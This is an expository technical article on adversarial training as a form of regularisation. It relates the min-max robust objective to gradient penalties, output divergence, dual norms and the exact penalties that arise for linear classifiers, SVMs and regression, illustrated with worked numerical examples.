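# Adversarial training as a regulariser: its relation to gradient penalties, output-divergence penalties and information objectives

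## The min-max objective and the penalties it is compared with

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail. Researchers turned to it after finding that image classifiers with excellent test accuracy fail on images that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. It makes a model harder to fool, and it also acts much like older techniques for keeping models simple. Several groups have tried to identify exactly which of those techniques it amounts to, and their answers differ.

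In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression classifier to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the class from the sign of the total. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. Each shift changes the total only slightly, but all the shifts move it in the same direction. If the weights averaged 0.05 in absolute size (an invented figure), the shifts over 784 pixels would move the total by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, and a total of 5 already corresponds to a probability of 99.3%.

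### The inner search and the outer fit

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training puts the largest loss near x in place of the loss at x:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the input, and ε, the perturbation radius, is its maximum size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, centred their work on this min-max problem. The inner maximisation corresponds to attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation to fitting a network that withstands the attack.

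The objective keeps the label y fixed throughout the ball, which assumes that the true class does not change there. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that a perturbation can change the true class, in which case the objective penalises a correct answer. This certainly happens at a large enough radius. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attack that can change each MNIST pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

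For a deep network no formula gives the worst δ, so training relies on a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the ball to its edge. The method is called descent because it minimises the negative of the loss. A single step of length ε from the clean input is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced earlier. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they took 7 steps of 2 with a radius of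 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

The true maximum loss is at least as high as the loss PGD finds, so training on PGD's output minimises an underestimate. To gauge the gap, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based searches get close to the true maximum, although, as they concede, isolated higher maxima could still exist.

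The outer fit then takes a gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbed inputs as fixed data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, provided the search has found the exact maximiser and it is unique. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, states a slightly looser condition that allows several maximisers if they all give the same gradient. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider uniqueness too strong an assumption for most real situations and complain that practitioners largely ignore the matter. In practice, the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of those perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack.

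### Measuring changes to inputs and outputs

The size of a change to the input in the objective depends on the norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any coordinate, the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the 1-norm is the sum of absolute changes. The same number can mean very different things in different norms. For example, a change of 0.3 to each of 784 pixels has maximum norm 0.3 but Euclidean norm 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

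Each norm has a dual norm, which measures slopes:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\, g\cdot\delta$$

The dual norm of g is the most that a linear function with slopes g can rise when its input moves by at most 1. Let g = (3, −4). Under the maximum norm, the best move is (1, −1), and the function rises by 7, the sum of the absolute slopes. Under the Euclidean norm, the best move points along g, and the function rises by 5. Under the 1-norm, the best move changes only the steeper coordinate, and the function rises by 4. A maximum-norm attack can move every pixel a little, so its effect depends on the sum of the absolute slopes. This is why 1-norms appear so often in results about such attacks.

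On the output side, a classifier computes a score z for each class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

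The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when outcomes follow p, and it is zero only when the two agree. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on a perturbed one. With the clean output as p, the divergence is 0.23 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and swapping p and q gives 0.31. Unlike cross-entropy, a divergence between clean and perturbed outputs can be computed without the true label.

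Mutual information averages such divergences. For an input X and some quantity Z that the network computes from it,

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big]$$

This measures how much, on average, learning the input changes one's beliefs about Z, or equivalently how much one can learn about the input from Z. It is zero when Z and the input are independent. The formula contains no distance between inputs, but the adversarial objective depends on one, so any argument that connects the two must introduce a distance separately.

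### What a regulariser does, and Bishop's noise

A regulariser is a term that one adds to the training loss so as to favour some models over others that fit the data about equally well. Weight decay is the commonest example:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}[L(w,x,y)]+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

With learning rate α, each gradient step multiplies the weights by 1 − 2αλ before applying the correction from the data, so a weight shrinks towards zero unless the data gradient keeps counteracting the decay. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. Weight decay doesn't depend on the inputs, but other penalties can, for instance by measuring how steeply the network's output changes at each training point.

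Random noise produces a penalty of that sort without anyone writing it down. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when one adds a small random vector to every input during training. Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and a squared-error loss, and let the noise have mean zero, variance η² in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Expanding f around x and averaging over the noise gives

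$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\approx\tfrac12(f-t)^2+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\Big[\|\nabla f\|_2^2+(f-t)\,\nabla^2 f\Big]$$

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives. (Bishop prints the last term with an additional factor of ½, a harmless slip, since the term is about to vanish.) The squared gradient is a sensible penalty: it is never negative and it favours smooth functions. The other term is awkward because it can be negative without limit. Bishop's main result disposes of it. The best possible f(x) without noise is the average target at x, and with noise it moves from there only by an amount of order η². At the minimum the averaged error f − t is therefore itself of order η², and the awkward term, which carries another η² in front, drops out to the order of the calculation. A penalty on squared first derivatives remains, which belongs to the family known as Tikhonov regularisers.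 The argument assumes plentiful data and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

For cross-entropy with a single probability f as output, the same steps give the penalty ‖∇f‖²/(f(1 − f)). In terms of the logit z, this is f(1 − f)‖∇z‖², which penalises the logit's gradient most where the network is undecided, even though the factor 1/(f(1 − f)) in the first form is largest where the network is confident.

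In the technical report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop compared noise with explicit penalties and early stopping, found them closely similar, and recommended the explicit penalty for most practical purposes.

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by the inner product of δ and the input gradient. For random noise with mean zero and scale η, this product averages to zero, so the leading change in the expected loss is of order η². A worst-case perturbation of size ε maximises the product, which raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) describes the coordinates' contributions as adding up in the worst case and cancelling under random noise. If the loss has the same slope in each of 784 pixels, a worst-case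 shift of ε per pixel changes it 28 times as much as shifts of the same size with typical random signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise. An MNIST network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at radius 0.25. The error was 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε per pixel and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Adversarial training on equal parts clean and perturbed examples reduced it to 17.9%. Adversarial training is therefore not equivalent to applying Bishop's noise penalty with a different coefficient.

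### Five meanings of "equivalent to a penalty"

The literature uses "equivalent" for claims of very different strength. Five of them need to be kept apart.

*Equality at every radius* is the strongest relation. The adversarial loss and the penalised loss are the same function of the weights for every ε, so either can replace the other. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove an equality of this kind for linear models in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

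For deep networks the typical claim is *equality to first order in the radius*. If the loss is smooth around x, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the gradient penalty from a first-order expansion of the loss. Its coefficient is ε/2 when training uses equal parts clean and perturbed examples. The approximation can fail because it omits a remainder that depends on how sharply the loss curves, and hence on the network's weights. A network trained with the penalty can have a loss that is flat at the data points but steep a short distance away, which makes the penalty small while the adversarial loss is large.

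Suggala and colleagues show that, for the logistic loss, the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε times the average, over the data, of the largest norm of the classifier score's gradient anywhere in the ball. Reducing this upper bound protects the network, but a network can be robust while the bound stays high. Concluding that adversarial training shrinks the penalty requires a lower bound on the adversarial loss. They give one for linear classifiers, but its penalty term is multiplied by the classifier's error rate, so the term shrinks as the classifier improves.

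Sometimes the two objectives are different functions but have *the same minimiser for some choice of coefficient*. Bishop's result is an approximate example. His penalties with and without second derivatives take different values for most networks, but they have the same minimiser to order η². Such a result describes the network that training reaches if it fully minimises the objective. It does not cover networks whose training stops before the minimum, and the coefficient that makes the minimisers match may depend on the data.

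Finally, two procedures can take *the same steps of the training algorithm*. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, compare PGD with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose to find the direction the matrix stretches most. Here the matrix holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. They prove that the two procedures coincide when the attack maximises the change in the logits, the network is exactly linear on the whole ball, and the step size goes to infinity. This sort of equivalence covers the search used in practice, including its imperfections, but does not automatically carry over to a different search. Sabelli gives a looser equivalence for least squares on Gaussian data: up to constants that do not depend on dimension, the risk under adversarial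 training evolves as it would under ordinary training with varying learning rate and weight decay.

Equality at every radius implies the others, as long as the inner search is exact. Few of the converses hold. For example, two objectives can agree to first order at each fixed set of weights and still have minimisers that are far apart.

### Four candidate penalties

In the gradient view, adversarial training penalises the dual norm of the input gradient. In the output view, it penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, called the output divergence. In the boundary view, it penalises data close to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In the information view, it reduces the mutual information between the input and what the network uses from it. The information bottleneck method does this by design, keeping information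 about the label and discarding the rest.

These can agree when the radius is small, because the derivatives of the network at x then determine the rise in the loss and the change in the outputs. The boundary view also has a small-radius limit. For two-class problems, Bungert and Schmitt start from an earlier result that adversarial training amounts to minimising ordinary risk plus a measure of the boundary's length that takes in the data within a distance ε on either side. As ε shrinks, this measure approaches ordinary length, weighted more heavily where data are dense.

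Curvature matters more at larger radii. Suppose that along one direction the loss has slope 1 and second derivative 20. A step of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01 through the slope and 0.001 through the curvature. At a step of 0.1, each contributes 0.1, so the gradient at x accounts for only half of the increase. Mądry and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they trained networks on single-step FGSM examples. The loss was often close enough to linear at small radii that one step found nearly the same examples as PGD, but at large radii the networks overfitted to the single-step examples and had no robustness to PGD.

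## Linear models, where the penalty can be written exactly

A linear model's loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so the worst-case loss can be calculated directly, without searching for the worst perturbation. The resulting formula is exact at every perturbation radius. It contains the dual norm of the weights, but inside the loss function rather than added to the loss as in ordinary regularisation.

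### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Consider a classifier that computes the score w·x and picks the label +1 or −1 according to its sign. (A constant added to the score would change nothing below, since perturbing the input leaves it alone.) The margin on an example, m = y(w·x), is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖∗ to ε‖w‖∗, so

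$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The margin falls by ε‖w‖∗ on every example. In a deep network the slopes vary from one input to the next, and the corresponding formula holds only to first order in ε.

The usual classification losses decrease as the margin grows, so the worst loss in the ball is the loss at the lowest margin. The logistic loss is the cross-entropy of a two-class model, and the hinge loss charges nothing once the margin reaches 1. They become

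$$\log\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(0,\;1-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

In regression, y is a number to predict, and the worst perturbation moves the prediction further from it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for convex losses of a linear score. The worst perturbation always pushes the score to one end of its range, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at the two ends.

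For example, let w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1) with label +1, and let each coordinate move by up to 0.1. The score and the margin are both 1. The dual norm of w is 2 + 1 = 3, so the margin can fall by at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1) produces this drop by moving x to (0.9, 1.1), where the score is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The logistic loss rises from 0.3133 to 0.4032, and the hinge loss from 0 to 0.3. In a regression model with the same weights and a target of 1, the squared error would rise from 0 to 0.09.

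### A penalty inside the loss

An ordinary regulariser λ‖w‖∗ with λ = ε would add 0.3 to the loss on every example. Adversarial training instead subtracts 0.3 from the margin, so the increase in loss depends on how large the margin was. The table below holds the weights, radius and label fixed and varies the input.

| Input | Margin, clean → worst | Logistic loss, clean → worst | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
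| (−1, 1) | −3 → −3.3 | 3.0486 → 3.3362 | 0.2876 |
| (1, 1) | 1 → 0.7 | 0.3133 → 0.4032 | 0.0899 |
| (3, 1) | 5 → 4.7 | 0.0067 → 0.0091 | 0.0023 |

The logistic loss changes at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) per unit of margin m, which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The penalty is therefore nearly the full 0.3 for a badly misclassified example and almost zero for a confidently correct one. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that this penalty can disappear as the model becomes confident, whereas a 1-norm penalty added to the loss remains.

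Adversarial training therefore need not keep the weights small. Multiplying w by 10 leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged. The margin on (1, 1) becomes 10 and falls to 7 under attack, so the worst-case loss drops from 0.4032 to 0.0009, whereas a penalty added to the loss would have grown from 0.3 to 3. If every training example stays on the correct side under its worst perturbation, scaling up the weights always lowers the adversarial loss. Scaling stops helping only when some example can cross the boundary, because its worst-case margin is then negative and becomes more so. In a linear classifier, adversarial training penalises a dual norm that is large *relative to the margins*.

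For a linear classifier, Suggala and colleagues bound the rise in the logistic loss below by (ε/2)‖w‖∗ times the error rate and above by ε‖w‖∗. The factor of ½ arises because, on misclassified examples, the loss changes at least half as fast as the margin. At a 4% error rate, the effective penalty could therefore be anywhere between 2% and 100% of ε‖w‖∗. They call the upper bound tight and conclude that adversarial training essentially penalises the dual norm. That conclusion seems too strong for accurate classifiers, given how small the penalty is in the third row of the table.

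The choice of norm still matters, because it determines which weights are penalised most. Suggala and colleagues construct a problem in which only k of the d input coordinates carry information about the label and the rest are noise. They consider a classifier with ideal weights on the k informative coordinates and weights of ±1/√(d − k) on the others. These useless weights have a Euclidean norm of 1 in any dimension, and they raise the error rate by at most two percentage points. But their 1-norm is √(d − k), so with 10,000 useless coordinates, a shift of 0.01 in each can lower the margin by 1. Let u be the vector of ideal weights. If u is long enough, a maximum-norm attack of radius 2‖u‖²/√(d − k) on the useless coordinates alone makes the classifier wrong on at least 95% of inputs. The useless weights add only modestly to the squared norm that weight decay penalises, whereas maximum-norm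 adversarial training penalises them heavily.

### Support vector machines and the adversary's budget

A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this is exactly a worst-case problem, though the adversary differs from the one in adversarial training. Theirs has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples:

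$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)=\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

The two sides are equal for every w and b, not just at the minimum, if no linear classifier perfectly separates the two classes of training data.

To prove the equality, we first bound the increase in loss. Each unit of budget used on an example lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖∗, and the hinge loss rises no faster than the margin falls, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the hinge loss rises at its full rate. Such an example exists for every w and b because the data are not separable. If the data are separable, some classifiers give every example a margin greater than 1, and the adversary must use part of the budget to reduce a margin to 1 before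 the loss starts to rise. For these classifiers, the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

This exception can arise in common practice because many SVMs use a kernel, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to a much larger set of features computed from the input. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the data are always separable in feature space, as Xu and colleagues note, so the equality can fail. Their kernel result concerns perturbations of the features, but they show separately that, under mild conditions, robustness to these implies robustness to small changes of the input.

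Adversarial training gives each example its own perturbation budget, so its objective differs from one with a shared budget. Suppose four examples have margins −0.5, 0.2, 1.5 and 3, and ‖w‖∗ = 3. An adversary with a shared budget of 0.4 uses it all on the first example and raises the total hinge loss by 1.2. If every example can move by 0.4, the losses rise by 1.2, 1.2, 0.7 and 0, a total of 3.1. This increase depends on how many examples lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so no fixed multiple of ‖w‖∗ equals it for every classifier.

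Xu and colleagues consider per-example budgets too conservative because they allow every example to suffer its worst-case disturbance at once. To cover every way of dividing a shared budget c among n examples, per-example budgets must let each example move by c, which allows a total disturbance of nc and produces an equally large penalty coefficient. They argue that this explains why ordinary SVMs often outperform classifiers trained against per-example perturbations when the real disturbance is non-adversarial noise. The objection is much weaker when an attacker can alter every input.

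### Linear regression: lasso, ridge and exact fits

With squared error, expanding the square separates the penalty from the loss. Let r_i be the residual on example i, meaning the target minus the prediction, and let r̄ be the average absolute residual over the n training examples. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\,\bar r\,\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

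The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² (weight decay). Adversarial training penalises the same norm as the lasso when the perturbations are limited in maximum norm, and the same norm as ridge regression when they are limited in Euclidean norm. Unlike λ, the coefficient of its middle term, 2εr̄, shrinks as the model fits better.

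Ribeiro and colleagues find conditions under which this coefficient stays constant. Suppose the targets are positive, each input coordinate averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then non-negative and the average prediction is zero, so r̄ equals the average target, which does not depend on the weights. The penalty now depends on ‖w‖∗ alone, and the solution is the same as that of the lasso or ridge for some λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. When the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar match holds approximately without the other conditions. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of each method varied.

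Adversarial training sets all the weights to zero once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X holds the inputs as rows and y the targets, whereas ridge only shrinks them towards zero. The difference comes from the middle term. At w = 0 the residuals equal the targets, so the adversarial penalty starts rising in proportion to ‖w‖∗ as soon as the weights leave zero, while ridge's squared penalty starts out flat.

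When a model has more weights than examples, so that many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every ε up to a positive threshold. Ridge and the lasso approach such a fit only as λ goes to zero. At an exact fit r̄ is zero, and a small departure from it adds about 2εr̄‖w‖∗ to the loss. The departure can reduce the last term of the expansion, but that term is proportional to ε², so for small ε the reduction is smaller than the increase.

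Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the resulting jump with a single example in which x has Euclidean length 1 and the target is 1. The best weights have the form w = ax, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression would give a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error also dropped abruptly at the threshold the theory predicts.

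So if the targets are noisy, adversarial training below the threshold fits the noise exactly and regularises only by choosing among the exact fits. This made predictions worse when Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic features. The lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training, each at its best setting, clearly outperformed the exact fit with the smallest 1-norm. The gap mostly closed as the number of features grew.

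The shrinking coefficient also lets the radius be chosen without knowing the noise level. A good λ for the lasso is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, r̄ grows with the noise, so the penalty adjusts automatically. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for a radius proportional to √(log p / n) times the largest absolute value in the inputs, where p is the number of features and n the number of examples. With enough data, this radius lies above the threshold for exact fits, so it avoids fitting the noise. On the wheat data, a radius chosen by a similar rule performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

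Statisticians already had a method with this property, the square-root lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the root mean squared error. It too is exactly equivalent to minimising the worst-case error, here when the perturbations to each feature have their own budget across the whole dataset. As with SVMs, dividing the budget differently gives a different regulariser.

In inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from X-ray measurements, a tiny measurement error can ruin the answer. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, report that for simple linear reconstruction methods, adversarial training is a convergent regularisation in the classical sense, meaning that the reconstruction approaches the one that perfect data would give as the noise vanishes.

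### Adversarial training and weight decay during training

The regression results above describe minimisers. Sabelli analyses the path of stochastic gradient descent towards them, for least squares with Euclidean perturbations and a fresh Gaussian example at every step. Let R be half the mean squared error and let c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which is the ratio of the average absolute value of a centred Gaussian variable to its standard deviation. The expansion of the square then becomes

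$$R_{\text{adv}}=R+c\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2R}+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

Write q = ‖w‖₂/√(2R), which is large when the model fits well for the size of its weights. The gradient is

$$\nabla R_{\text{adv}}=(1+c\,\varepsilon q)\,\nabla R+\Big(\varepsilon^2+\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{q}\Big)w$$

This has the form of a gradient step with weight decay, with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + cεq and a ridge coefficient equal to the second bracket divided by the first. At ε = 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 5 increases the learning-rate multiplier from 1.2 to 3.0 and reduces the ridge coefficient from 0.87 to 0.11. Weight decay therefore weakens as the fit improves, much as the classification penalty weakens on confident examples.

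Sabelli compares this with explicitly regularised training in which the learning rate and the ridge coefficient follow the same formulas. In the high-dimensional limit, the average motion of the weights follows the same equation in both cases, and only the size of the random fluctuations differs. Over a fixed stretch of training, the risks and the squared weight norms differ by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.18ε², provided that both quantities stay bounded and away from zero. Simulations show close agreement. The match requires coefficients that keep changing with R and ‖w‖, so weight decay with a fixed λ would generally follow a different path. If q converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression with the limiting coefficient. Sabelli's theorem assumes that q converges, and simulations support this assumption.

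For targets without noise and a very small learning rate, the limiting ridge coefficient has two thresholds in the radius ε, which match an earlier result about the minimiser. When the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the thresholds are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Below the first, the coefficient is zero and training recovers the true weights. At ε = 1 the coefficient is 1, which halves every weight, and from the second threshold upwards all the weights are zero. These radii are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about √d. With noisy targets there is no range without shrinkage, because R cannot reach zero, so q stays finite and the formula gives a positive ridge coefficient at every positive radius.

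## First view: adversarial training penalises the input gradient

For a deep network, the input gradient can play the role of a linear model's weights, as long as the perturbation ball is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear within it.

### The first-order expansion

Write g for the input gradient at x. The loss at a perturbed input is then

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+g\cdot\delta+r(\delta)$$

where the remainder r(δ) covers whatever the slopes at x miss. Within the ball, g·δ reaches at most ε‖g‖∗, by the definition of the dual norm. Suppose that along any direction of unit length the second derivative of the loss stays between −C and C. The remainder is then at most Cε²/2 in size, and

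$$L+\varepsilon\|g\|_*-\tfrac12C\varepsilon^2\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\tfrac12C\varepsilon^2$$

The upper bound means that a small gradient protects the network if the curvature is also small. The lower bound supports the claim that adversarial training penalises the gradient, because a network with a large gradient can't have a low adversarial loss unless its loss curves sharply. Strictly, both bounds require a smooth network. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so their loss has kinks.

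For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$g=J^\top(p-e_y)$$

The Jacobian J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, one row per logit. The vector p holds the predicted probabilities, and e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore small when the logits barely change with the input or when the network is confident and correct.

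The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) provides a check on the estimate ε‖g‖∗, because its exact losses are known. At a radius of 0.1, the estimated increases in loss for the inputs (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1) are 0.2858, 0.0807 and 0.0020. The true increases are 0.2876, 0.0899 and 0.0023, so the estimate is at most about 14% too low. With weights 10 times larger and a radius of 0.4, the input (1, 1) has a margin of 10 and an estimated increase of 0.0005, but the worst perturbation lowers the margin to −2 and raises the loss by 2.1. The estimate fails even though the score is linear, because the logistic loss is almost flat at a confident prediction and much steeper at the lower margins the perturbation reaches.

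Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive a guarantee for individual images that includes this error. A cross-entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier is right. With that threshold, their condition for an image to be safe within radius ε is

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)<\log 2$$

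where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size ε. Take an image with a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of dual norm 10. At a radius of 0.03, the first two terms add up to 0.4, so the guarantee holds if ω is below 0.29. For real networks Finlay and Oberman can only estimate ω, so in practice the guarantee is approximate.

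The condition also shows how a network can have small gradients without being robust. Dividing all the logits by a large constant shrinks the gradients, but it also moves every class probability towards 1/N, where N is the number of classes. This raises the loss on correctly classified images, which offsets the benefit of the smaller gradients. Finlay and Oberman give this as one explanation of gradient masking, where small gradients make a network look more robust than it is.

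### Training on clean and attacked inputs

The coefficient of ε/2 for training on equal parts clean and perturbed examples comes from Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. If δ is the worst perturbation of size ε, then to first order

$$\tfrac12L(x)+\tfrac12L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$$

Training only on attacks of radius ε/2 gives the same expression, so to first order, adding clean examples is equivalent to halving the radius. The two objectives differ at second order. If the loss has second derivative κ along the attack direction, the mixture adds κε²/4 to the loss, while the smaller attack adds κε²/8.

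The updates to the weights agree as well. Let v be the worst direction, so that δ = εv. With the perturbed input held fixed, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L(x+\varepsilon v)\approx\nabla_\theta L(x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta(g\cdot v)$$

Since v attains the maximum that defines ‖g‖∗, Danskin's theorem implies that differentiating g·v with v held fixed gives the derivative of ‖g‖∗. Each training step therefore follows the gradient of the penalised loss to first order, even though the algorithm never computes a penalty.

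The attack's norm determines the penalty's norm. Training against maximum-norm attacks such as FGSM penalises the 1-norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against Euclidean attacks penalises the gradient's Euclidean length. This leads to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Double backpropagation first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights.

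The second pass is expensive in large networks, so Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

$$\|g\|_*\approx\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

Here d is the attack direction at unit size and h is a small step (0.001 in the paper). Setting h = ε and adding ε times this estimate to the clean loss cancels the clean terms and leaves L(x + εd), the loss that single-step adversarial training minimises. At any radius ε, single-step training is therefore exactly a gradient penalty that uses a coarse estimate of the gradient. How much it constrains the true gradient depends on how accurate the estimate is at a step of ε.

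### Squared gradients

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate Euclidean attacks with double backpropagation, but Finlay and Oberman describe Drucker and LeCun's penalty as the *squared* norm of the gradient. A slightly different adversary produces the square. Suppose that the adversary has no fixed radius and instead pays ‖δ‖²/(2τ) for a perturbation δ, where a larger τ makes distance cheaper. Write G for the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, the adversary chooses a distance t to maximise

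$$tG-\frac{t^2}{2\tau}$$

The best distance is t = τG, and the net gain is τG²/2. This adversary moves further where the loss is steeper, which is where the square comes from. For a loss whose second derivative is at most C in every unit direction, Finlay and Oberman bound the gain by

$$\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau C)}\,G^2$$

provided that τ is below 1/C. Beyond that point, the loss could curve upwards faster than the cost does, and the bound fails.

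The squared penalty puts more weight on large gradients than the plain penalty does. Suppose one example has a gradient norm of 3 and another a norm of 1. Reducing either norm by 0.1 lowers the plain penalty by 0.1. The same reduction lowers the squared penalty by 0.59 for the first example and 0.19 for the second, so training with the squared penalty mainly reduces the largest gradients and has little effect on small ones.

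### Random noise and the number of pixels

Bishop's noise penalty also contains a squared gradient, but its coefficient is far smaller for perturbations of equal size. Suppose a network has one output f, squared-error loss ½(f − t)² for a target t, and 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its output is wrong by 0.5, and f is linear near x with a gradient of Euclidean length 1. A worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 increases the error to 0.6 and the loss by 0.055. Random noise with the same root-mean-square length increases the expected loss by 0.01/(2 × 3,072), or about 0.0000016, which is about 34,000 times less.

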